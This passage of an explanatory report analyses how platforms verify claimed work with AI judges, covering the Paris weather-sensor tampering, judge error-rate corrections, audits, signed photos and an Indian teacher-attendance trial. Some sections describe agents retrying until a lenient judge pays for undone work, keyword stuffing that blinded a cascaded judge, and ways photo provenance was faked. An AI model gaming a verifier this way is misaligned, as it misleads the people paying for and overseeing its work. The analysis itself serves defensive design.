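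It happened again on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while humidity dropped sharply.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that bettors won $14,000 on the first day's jump and $20,000 on the second's. Other reports give somewhat different amounts. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the winner on 15 April staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. If the trader held the bet to the end, the price implied about a half-percent chance of winning. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual bet.

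Bettors had put about $1.4 million into the two days' markets, and each day's volume was more than twice the usual. Those who had correctly expected an ordinary spring day of about 18°C lost their stakes to those who had bet on a spike.

An AI judge asked whether the station had recorded 22°C would have correctly answered yes. However skillfully it read the station's log, that answer would still have been wrong about how warm Paris got, which is what people thought they were betting on.

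### What investigators know about the cause

Météo-France complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. This evidence makes an accidental fault less likely, but Météo-France didn't say what it had found.

The popular explanation is that someone heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer. This comes from speculation by weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users on internet forums, some of whom suggested a cigarette lighter instead. Either could heat a sensor, but none of the reports includes a witness, a recording or a device as evidence. The trader who won on 15 April later deleted their account, which looks suspicious but doesn't show that they touched the sensor or knew who did.

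ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from the French gambling regulator, reports that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national police office for cybercrime. The notice still says only that the sensors "may have been hacked", and it names no suspect. No arrest, charge or official finding seems to have been publicly reported since. The regulator criticised Polymarket for not verifying its users' identities, which makes it harder to find out who profited. On 16 July, it ordered French internet providers to block the site, mainly for promoting illegal gambling.

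There is strong evidence that two jumps in the readings were unnatural, and the payouts on bets tied to them are well documented. No one has proven who caused the jumps, how they did it, or whether they won the money.

### Other stations nearby

Other weather stations in the area already provided a second source in this case. None of them recorded the spike on 15 April, according to an analysis by the French firm Bubblemaps, reported by NPR. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, had noticed the first jump the same evening because the rest of the afternoon had been so much cooler. The fall in humidity is weaker evidence because any source of heat lowers the relative humidity of air. It confirms that the air at the sensor got warmer, but not that the cause was artificial.

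The bets were settled on the day's maximum temperature, which made the sensor unusually easy to exploit. A single high reading can set the maximum, so twelve minutes of warm air can decide the result. If the bets had used the day's average temperature, even half an hour of readings 5°C too high would have raised it by only about 0.1°C.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched to the station at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget. The new site may be better protected, but bets that rely on one sensor there have the same weakness. Comparing several stations would have exposed jumps of four or five degrees. This comparison would be less useful against a smaller disturbance, since readings a few kilometres apart often differ by a degree and half a degree can be enough to win a bet.

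Parametric insurance has the same weakness because it pays when a measurement meets a set condition, such as a temperature above a threshold, without requiring the customer to prove a loss. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who runs a company that certifies such policies for clients at Charles de Gaulle, was among those who reported the strange readings to Météo-France. Hallali told Insurance Journal that the manipulation was spotted so quickly because this work involves watching the airport's station closely.

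## How many false claims are paid at a given error rate?

The cost of a lenient judge depends on how many false claims it receives. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 claims a month for jobs that pay $20 each, and 286 of the claims are false. Its AI judge accepts 96% of true claims (a sensitivity of 0.96) and 75% of false ones (a specificity of 0.25). These illustrative rates are close to what Jain and colleagues found for comments on student programs, but a judge of photos or reports could do much better or worse.

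The judge accepts 686 of the 714 true claims and 214 of the 286 false ones. The platform pays out $18,000, and about $4,300 of it (24%) goes to false claims. For any base rate b, the share is:

share of payments that are false = b × (1 − specificity) / [b × (1 − specificity) + (1 − b) × sensitivity]

The table gives the result for this judge and for a stricter one that accepts only 5% of false claims.

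| Claims that are false | Pass rate, lenient judge | False payments, lenient judge | False payments, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 29% | 90.0% | 24% | 2% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 44% | 5% |

The lenient judge protects the platform very little, because the share of payments that go to false claims is only a little lower than the share of claims that are false. The pass rate also barely reveals the problem, since it falls by only about 10 percentage points as the share of false claims rises from 1% to 50%.

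### What a 90% pass rate implies

The platform sees 900 acceptances, but not the 286 false claims. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two ways a claim can pass. If t is the share of claims that are true, then:

pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

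t = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, t is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

The denominator, 0.21, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. This judge would pass 75% of claims if all were false and 96% if all were true, a difference of only 21 percentage points. A small change in the pass rate therefore changes the estimate substantially: a pass rate of 92% instead of 90% would imply that 81% of claims are true rather than 71%.

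The correction works much better with a more accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, for a J of 0.84. The paper then used these rates to correct the model's results on up to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed the same.

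The correction fails if the judge never rejects anything. In the example, a 100% pass rate would imply that 119% of the claims are true. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real batch of work by transaction agents in which an AI judge flagged no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23 that no formula could recover from the judge's verdicts alone.

### How many claims people have to label

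To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to establish the truth of a sample of claims that the judge has also assessed. The uncertainty in t then comes from three sources: the number of claims the judge has assessed (n), the number of labelled false claims (m₀) and the number of labelled true claims (m₁). With P for the pass rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately:

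variance of t = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly, for example by adding two imaginary verdicts, one correct and one wrong, to each labelled group. This makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

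Suppose the platform labels 100 true and 100 false claims and finds the same error rates as in the example. With 1,000 judged claims, the adjusted interval for the share of true claims runs from 54% to 95%, so the platform couldn't tell whether 5% or 46% of its claims are false.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the pass rate is 30%. But their formula seems to require about 200 labels of each kind, since 100 of each gives an interval of about 13 points. Their example is also an easy case, because the corrected success rate is 0% and the interval can't extend below zero.

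For the judge in the example, a 10-point interval would take about 2,400 labels, even with unlimited judged claims. The platform could get the same precision without the judge by checking about 310 randomly chosen claims. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project page for the student-program research, labelling five sets of feedback, or roughly 5,000 comments, took about 200 person-hours. At that pace, 2,400 labels would take almost 100 hours and 310 would take about 12. Checking whether physical work was done could take much longer per claim.

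A platform that only needs to estimate its overall success rate may not need the judge. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than direct checks with the same number of labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

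The labelled sample can have a different share of false claims from the live claims, but the judge's error rates must be the same on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the error rates differed between two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but an AI judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. A platform could make the same mistake if it measured a judge on one contractor's reports and used the results to compare that contractor with another.

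Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model. PPI++ was the most reliable of the corrections tested. It starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that rate, making smaller adjustments when the judge is worse.

### Trying again

So far, each claimant has had one attempt. If a judge accepts 5% of false claims and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a $20 payment, each attempt is worth $1 on average, so it pays to keep trying as long as another photo costs less than $1. With the lenient judge in the example, at least one of two attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

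Retries also help honest workers. At GPT-6 Astra's error rates in RealityBench, a second, independent attempt would cut the share of workers rejected despite adequate photos from 32% to about 10%. But it would also raise the share of inadequate submissions that eventually pass from 12% to about 23%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others and some wrong answers are more convincing. In a maths example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Judges' mistakes are correlated too. In another set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

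This makes resubmitting the same evidence less effective than the 40% implies. In an extreme case, the judge always accepts the same 5% of fake photos and always rejects the rest. The average false acceptance rate is still 5%, but ten attempts with the same photo succeed only 5% of the time. Resubmitting is also less likely to help an honest worker whose photo the judge wrongly rejects.

But a claimant can change the photo between attempts, and may learn from each rejection what to change. Once they find a fake that the judge always accepts, they can use the same method on every later job. Correlated errors therefore make the first success harder to get but much more valuable, and for someone who makes many claims, the added value could easily outweigh the added difficulty.

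Software agents can also make repeated attempts without intending to cheat. Suppose an agent completes a difficult task in 5% of attempts, and the stricter judge accepts 96% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Each attempt has a 4.8% chance of a correct acceptance and a 4.75% chance of a false one. If the agent stops at the first acceptance, it gets paid within ten independent attempts about 63% of the time, and about half of those payments are for work it hasn't done. Allowing more attempts would increase the number of payments but not the share that are correct.

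*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar effect with code checked by human-written tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and faulty code was more likely to pass the tests on the harder tasks that remained. When accepting faulty code carried a penalty, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

Taking a majority vote of several verdicts on the same claim can also increase the share of accepted claims that are false. Iyengar shows that this happens when voting raises the acceptance rate for false claims by a larger factor than the rate for true ones. In the running example, a vote of three independent verdicts would accept 84% of false claims instead of 75%, and 99.5% of true claims instead of 96%. The share of payments going to false claims would rise from 24% to 25%. Real AI judges met Iyengar's condition for this increase on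 one benchmark but not on another.

### When an audit makes a false claim unprofitable

An audit, an independent check of a sample of claims, can deter people from making false ones. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than the alternatives. On this view, the platform needs only enough audits to make people expect that a false claim will leave them worse off.

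Suppose a false claim costs nothing to make and the judge accepts it. The platform audits a share a of accepted claims before paying, and an audit always detects a false one. A claimant who gets caught loses the payment w and pays a penalty F. The expected gain is:

(1 − a) × w − a × F

This reaches zero when a = w / (w + F). For a $20 payment and an $80 penalty, the platform has to audit 20% of accepted claims.

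A more realistic version includes the judge's false acceptance rate q, the chance d that an audit detects a false claim, and the cost c of making the false evidence. The expected gain becomes:

q × [w − a × d × (w + F)] − c

The audit probability at which a false claim stops paying is then:

a = (w − c/q) / [d × (w + F)]

| Situation, for a $20 payment | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
| $80 penalty, free evidence, perfect audits | 20% |
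| Same, but audits detect only half of false claims | 40% |
| Same as the first row, but evidence costs $3 and the judge accepts 75% of false claims | 16% |
| $3 evidence and audits that detect half | 32% |
| $5 penalty, free evidence, perfect audits | 80% |
| No penalty, free evidence, perfect audits | 100% |

If an audit detects fewer than 20% of false claims, an $80 penalty isn't enough even when the platform audits everything.

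The judge's accuracy appears in the formula only together with the cost of faking. If a fake costs $3 and the judge accepts 5% of fakes, the average return is $1, which is less than the fake costs, so no audit is needed to deter faking. If an image generator reduces the cost to almost nothing, the same judge barely changes the audit probability needed, because a nearly free attempt is worth making even with a small chance of success.

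That applies to someone who can't or won't do the work. A worker who can do it will compare cheating with honest work. Suppose the worker values the effort at $12. With a judge that accepts 96% of true claims, honest work is worth $7.20 on average (0.96 × $20 − $12). If fakes are free and pass 75% of the time, cheating is worth less than honest work once the platform audits a little over 10% of accepted claims. Rejecting more honest work makes cheating relatively more attractive. If the judge accepted only 68% of true claims, honest work would be worth $1.60 and the platform would need to audit about 18% of accepted claims.

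The platform doesn't have to audit every claim to keep people honest. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied two people who share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome. A simple contract requires an audit whenever that person reports a bad outcome, which lets them owe less or collect insurance. Townsend showed that auditing these reports at random can be better, because the threat of an audit still keeps the person honest with fewer audits. The result assumes that audits are always accurate and that both people know the odds.

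Successful audits can look like a waste of money because they find no false claims. Suppose that auditing 20% of accepted claims deters all 286 false claims in the example. The judge would then accept 686 true claims, and the platform would audit about 137 of them. At an assumed $10 per audit, that costs $1,370 a month, compared with $4,300 in false payments before. But every audit would confirm honest work, so a manager might stop the audits, and false claims would become profitable again.

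### Claimants with nothing to lose

Under the formula, heavier penalties allow less frequent audits. A $1,980 penalty would reduce the audit probability needed for a $20 job to 1%. Becker recognised that this appears to save money, since fines cost society little to collect and catching people is expensive, but whether it does depends on how offenders feel about risk. If they like taking risks, a higher chance of getting caught deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty. Becker cites evidence of this pattern for several serious crimes.

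A penalty also only deters people who can pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people who can't fully pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do will engage in the harmful activity too often. A claimant with $5 to lose faces a $5 penalty even if the platform's terms set a larger one, so deterring them takes an audit probability of 80%.

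An anonymous claimant may have nothing to lose by submitting a fake. If the fake costs nothing to make, a platform that audits before paying would have to audit every claim even to bring the expected gain down to zero. If the platform audits after paying and can't get the money back, the claimant keeps the $20 even when caught, so no number of audits will deter them. Closing their account does little if they can open another, as curl's maintainers found.

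*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in online communities and finds that people can still cooperate if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a good reputation. An established account then has value that its owner can lose, which works like F in the formula. The drawback is that honest newcomers get the same poor treatment as dishonest ones.

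### When claimants learn the rules

All these calculations treat the base rate as fixed or assume that claimants know the odds exactly. In practice, claimants learn gradually which false claims get paid. Under the audit model, everyone cheats at a 19% audit rate and nobody does at 21%, but real claimants have different costs and can only guess the rate. If they notice that the platform never audits jobs under $10, the average audit rate won't deter them from cheating on those jobs.

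The correction for the success rate still works when only the base rate changes. Suppose news of the lenient judge spreads and the share of false claims rises from 29% to 50%. The pass rate falls to 85.5%, and the formula correctly gives a success rate of 50%.

Estimating the share of true claims from the pass rate fails if claimants learn which evidence the judge accepts. Suppose half of the claims are false, and the share of false claims that the judge accepts rises from 75% to 90%. The pass rate rises to 93%, and almost half of the payments go to false claims. A platform that still used the old error rates would calculate that 86% of claims were true and conclude that claimants had become more honest.

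## Which verification designs reduce payment for false claims?

A platform can make false evidence harder to produce, check a claim against a source the claimant doesn't control, send doubtful cases to human reviewers, or change how it pays. Researchers have tested few of these designs with real money at stake. The best field experiment, on teachers' pay in India, began in 2003 and used film cameras, so it didn't test AI judges.

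### Taking the photo inside the app

With an in-app camera, claimants have to take the photo in the platform's own app and can't upload one from the phone's gallery. This stops them from submitting an old photo, but they can still photograph a print or a screen, as some users of India's attendance app did.

A claimant with some technical skill can also bypass the lens by using a virtual camera, a program that feeds prepared images to an app as if they came from the real camera. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that the app can't solve this by signing its own photos, because the signature only confirms that the app received certain pixels, and the app can't tell whether the camera's sensor produced them.

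In-app capture is a small burden on honest workers if their phones work and the app can store photos until they have a signal. Anyone whose phone fails needs another way to submit evidence, or they will lose pay for work they have done.

### A request nobody could predict

The platform can also ask for something the claimant couldn't have known in advance, such as a random code written on a card and photographed beside the finished work. This is meant to stop claimants from using old photos or fakes they prepared earlier.

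The closest evidence comes from identity checks on live video. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded six volunteers in 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions in which software replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's in real time. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then the system asked for five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head or covering an eye.

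A detector trained without examples from either face-swapping tool separated fake sessions from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 across the actions. The complete system accepted 2.8% of the fake sessions (two) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones (four). The actual rejection rate for genuine sessions could be higher, because the researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time.

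Some requests didn't help. When people covered part of their face, the detector did worse against one of the tools than when they sat still (0.840 compared with 0.910). This may be because that tool had a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the false face, but Firc and colleagues didn't test it with the setting off. Platforms therefore have to retest their requests as faking tools improve.

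Photos of work could be easier or harder to fake than live faces. An image editor can probably add a card with the right code to an old picture, so a better request involves the work itself. For example, a worker who has fitted a sign could film themselves pulling on each corner within a few minutes of the request. Honest workers then have to stay on site until the request arrives, and some will fail because they misunderstand it.

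### Time and location

A random request also lets the platform check when a photo was taken without relying on the phone's clock. If the platform's server issues a code at 2:00 p.m. and receives the photo at 2:03 p.m., an unedited photo showing that code must have been taken during those three minutes.

Location is harder to check, because the platform usually relies on what the phone reports. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS location in a signed photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A checking tool accepted the photo and displayed the false location. Even without tampering, readings can be wrong, especially among tall buildings. A reading two streets away is therefore a poor reason to withhold $75, though it does justify a follow-up question.

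### What a signed photo proves

The Pixel photo carried a provenance record that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program that follows the standard writes a list of statements about the file, such as which device made it and any edits, then ties the list to the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with a checking tool can see who signed the file and whether the protected parts have changed since.

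A signed record helps against later editing, such as removing the parked vehicles from the fire-safety photo. A claimant who edits a signed photo either breaks the signature or adds the edit to the record. They can also delete the record, so the protection is strong only if the platform requires one.

However, a camera can sign a fake. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack generated a picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and placed it in a file from a second camera that couldn't sign. He then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to combine exposures, and the camera signed the pug picture as a photo it had taken.

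Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would cancel the certificates used to validate those signatures. But the verification tools didn't check for cancelled certificates by default. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's tool still reported a signature from the camera as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the cancellation. They also found that someone can replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection, and that a signed file from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it.

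A platform can avoid some of these problems by checking each file on arrival, with the test for cancelled certificates switched on, and storing the result. When PetaPixel's source forced that test, the pug picture failed. Better hardware would also help. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that an ordinary camera working offline can't provide high-confidence records unless its hardware has a secure area for signing.

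Even perfect hardware would sign a photo of a staged scene, because the device, place and time would all be correct. C2PA (2025) notes that its records don't establish whether the information in them is true, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same point about the scene being photographed.

Taking a screenshot or converting the file may remove a photo's signed record, so honest claimants can easily lose it, and many have no device that makes one. A missing record should therefore leave open whether the photo is genuine. Rejecting every unsigned photo would mostly penalise people with older phones.

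### The teachers and the cameras

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) tested date-stamped photos as proof of attendance in a job where most of the difficulty was showing up. Seva Mandir, a charity in rural Rajasthan, ran small schools with one teacher each, and 44% of its teachers were absent when researchers visited in August 2003. The researchers randomly assigned 57 schools to get cameras and 56 to continue as before.

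In the camera schools, a student photographed the teacher and the other children at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month if they had ten or fewer counted days, plus 50 rupees for each day beyond ten, up to a maximum of about 1,300. Teachers in the other schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

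Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. These figures come from unannounced monthly visits, not from the cameras, so false photos can't explain the difference. Children in the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests after a year. Teachers who were present were as likely to be teaching as those in the other schools.

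The photos were only moderately accurate. On the 1,337 days with both photos and a visit, the two agreed 80% of the time. In 13% of cases the school was open but the photos didn't count, often because they were less than five hours apart. In the other 7%, or 88 cases, the school was closed but the photos were valid.

If 79% of these visits found an open school, as in the camera schools generally, the photos failed on about 16% of visits to open schools and passed on about 31% of visits to closed ones. Some of the 88 cases where the photos passed but the school was closed were innocent, for instance because the visitor came after the school day had ended. In 54 of them, about 19% of visits to closed schools under the same assumption, the teacher was in both photos but had left in the middle of the day.

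The check halved absence despite substantial error rates. A likely reason is that cheating was nearly as much work as teaching. To fake a full day, a teacher had to be at a remote school twice, five hours apart, with eight children each time. Faking a photo with an image generator takes far less effort, so a similar photo rule might achieve much less today.

The setting also helped in other ways. Seva Mandir controlled its own schools and could change how it paid teachers, according to *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Staff put heavy tape and a seal over the camera buttons that set the date. Pay also mattered more than observation. In Duflo and colleagues' model of teachers' decisions, the money alone could account for all of the difference in attendance between the groups.

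Seva Mandir also had safeguards for honest teachers. It capped the deductions at 500 rupees. If a camera broke, the teacher had 48 hours to phone a hotline, and Seva Mandir sent a replacement and credited the missing day. Many teachers still disliked the strict rules, under which a day of four hours and 55 minutes did not count.

A later scheme used time and date stamps to monitor government nurses, who were also absent about 44% of the time. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster explain in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* that a charity recorded attendance and the government was supposed to punish the worst absentees. According to Duflo and colleagues, absence fell by about half in the first few months. The government then began granting many exemptions, and the monitored nurses were soon absent as often as unmonitored nurses, although the monitoring continued. A verification system that reliably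 detects false claims can still fail if someone with authority keeps excusing them.

### A source the claimant doesn't control

The unannounced school visits checked the outcome directly, which is the best protection against a staged photo. For software, this means looking in the database or file where the result should be. For physical work, someone usually has to visit the site. Debevoise lists site visits among insurers' options, along with live video in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. Live video costs less than a visit, but the adjuster sees only what the camera can show.

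The person who benefits from the work can also confirm it. False success was rare in the telecom tasks, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result. Confirmation works best when the beneficiary has no stake in the payment, as when a tenant reports whether a landlord's contractor fixed the heating. A hirer who pays the worker has a reason to reject good work, and a tenant related to the contractor may confirm work that was never done.

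Comparing two sensors helps if the same trick can't easily affect both. A second thermometer a few kilometres from the one at Charles de Gaulle airport was useful because warming both would have taken two people or a lot of driving. It would have added very little if it had been on the same pole.

A platform has to decide what to do when its checks disagree. Suppose a photo check and a door sensor each accept 20% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent and the platform requires both to accept, it accepts only 4% of false claims but rejects 19% of true ones. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer avoids most of those wrong rejections but takes the reviewer's time.

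### Fixed criteria and a judge that can decline

A judge can go wrong at the verdict stage by adjusting its standard to the submission. Microsoft's Universal Verifier avoids this by writing its criteria before it sees an agent's work. A platform can also publish the criteria with the job, so that honest workers know which photos to take. But criteria fixed in advance are rigid, as the teachers found with their five-hour rule, and publishing them also lets claimants learn what to fake.

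A grading system can also withhold a verdict when the judge's confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which cheap models judge first, stronger models take the low-confidence cases, and no verdict is given if the strongest model's confidence is also low. The method was designed to choose the better of two texts.

This design needs a reliable measure of confidence. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't provide one, as even GPT-4 was overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore show the judge a few examples labelled by one person and ask for a verdict, then repeat this with other people's examples, usually five times in total. They treat disagreement among these "simulated annotators" as a sign of low confidence.

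The system then needs a threshold for how confident the judge must be to decide a case. People label a calibration set of about 500 comparisons. The software starts with a very strict threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases the judge would decide at that threshold, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It stops at the last threshold where this limit is below the target.

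Suppose the target is 10%. At one threshold the judge decides 200 cases and gets 12 wrong, or 6%. The upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the software can try a lower threshold. There the judge decides 250 cases and gets 20 wrong. That is only 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the software keeps the earlier threshold. With α for the target and δ for the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set, the guarantee is:

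P(judge agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

In the tests, δ was 10%, and the target should therefore hold in at least 90% of runs.

| Material | Target agreement | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63% | 91% |
| Chatbot answers, cheaper settings | 80% | 78% | 91% |

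GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot answers when it had to decide every case. People disagreed with each other more on the cases that the system declined to judge, so declining them made sense.

If a judge decided 56% of claims for a $20 job, people would have to review the other 440 of every 1,000. At the illustrative $1 per review used earlier, that would cost $440, or about 2% of the payments. But reviewers who see only the same photo may do little better than the judge, so they need to be able to phone the worker, request another picture or send someone to look.

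### Where the guarantee stops

A buyer could easily misread the guarantee, because it limits wrong acceptances and wrong rejections combined. A judge that accepts every claim would meet a 90% agreement target if 10% of claims were false. A payment system should limit the share of accepted claims that are false, and calibrate on accepted claims only. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 2% requires independently checking about 150 randomly chosen accepted claims and finding none false.

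The original guarantee also concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead limits errors measured against reference answers. Its judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict.

The error rate stayed within the target in all of Badshah and colleagues' main tests, but with a strict target of 5%, the judges decided at most 21% of cases, and often none. The judges were small models, so stronger ones might decide more. Searching helped a lot when the target was looser. With a 20% target, one judge decided 7% of the questions in a set of real Google queries from memory and 82% once it could search. For a payment system, this suggests looking for a second source before passing a case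 to a person. The researchers didn't test what people would do with the remaining cases.

Other recent designs change how the judge decides. *SCOPE* (2026) shows the judge two answers in both orders and combines its preferences. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several answers to a shortlist, then picks one only if it can certify the choice.

All these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee still held when the answers came from chatbots that weren't in the calibration set, but those chatbots weren't trying to exploit the judge. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent findings that such guarantees fail when the data change, unless someone verifies them again.

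Claimants can also exploit the rule that decides which cases are escalated to a better judge. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) tested a system in which a simple keyword program judged first and passed a case to a language model only when its confidence was low. On one set of financial rules, the system did about as well as the language model alone on ordinary text, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers stuffed the text with keywords. The keyword program gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the language model never saw those cases. A platform should therefore also send a random sample of confident acceptances to human reviewers.

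### When a panel of judges helps

A panel of judges can help when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts about 10%, and all three accept less than 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, both rates are 20%, so the platform pays for two extra judges without accepting fewer false claims.

Real panels seem to be much closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 between the errors of a typical pair of judges. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth, where ρ is the average correlation:

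effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges would hardly help, since even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. This is consistent with the photo test, in which a vote of 26 models did no better than the best single model.

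Requiring every judge to accept a claim protects the buyer but also rejects more claims from honest workers. Giving the judges different evidence is probably more useful than adding similar models. One judge could examine a photo while another compares the invoice with the supplier's records. A forger would have to pass both checks.

### Paying in a way that discourages false claims

Random audits deter false claims, but only weakly if a caught claimant loses only the payment. The audits also provide independently checked claims for recalibrating the judge.

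A deposit gives the claimant something to lose, like the $80 penalty in the earlier audit example. Even a $20 deposit would halve the audits needed there, compared with no penalty. But deposits burden honest workers, who may not have $80 to spare when they want a $20 job. They could also lose the deposit to a mistaken audit. If the platform audits 20% of claims and wrongly fails 2% of the honest ones it audits, an honest worker with an $80 deposit loses an average of $0.40 per job, including the lost $20 payment.

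Delaying payment can have much the same effect without asking workers for cash. Someone with four earlier $20 payments on hold has $80 at stake. The delay also leaves time for a complaint or an audit result to arrive. Seva Mandir paid teachers every two months, after collecting the film. Workers effectively lend the platform money during the hold, so it should be short and have a fixed end date. Keeping a worker's pay for earlier honest work is a harsh penalty, so the platform should do it only after a person has confirmed the fraud.

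Larger jobs can have staged payments, each tied to work that someone can check before the next stage hides it. For example, a builder might receive part of the money when the pipes are in and the rest when the wall is closed. An inspector who came only at the end would have to rely on a photo of the pipes.

A limit on resubmissions stops claimants from trying fakes until one passes. But honest workers need at least one more attempt, because judges often reject adequate photos. A reasonable compromise is to allow one retake with a new random request, then pass the case to a person. The platform should explain fixable problems, such as a blurred number, but not reveal which signs of forgery it noticed.

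Appeals protect honest workers who still fail verification. There seems to be little good evidence on how often appeals correct an automated refusal to pay. Seva Mandir's hotline is a good model because it set a deadline and offered a replacement camera and a clear remedy.

The nurses' scheme shows the opposite danger. J-PAL concluded that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. So a platform should limit the grounds for an exception, record each one, and have someone outside the local chain of command audit a sample. An appeal also gives a dishonest claimant another attempt, so the reviewer should look for new evidence instead of only re-examining the old photo.

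### An illustration for a $20 photo task

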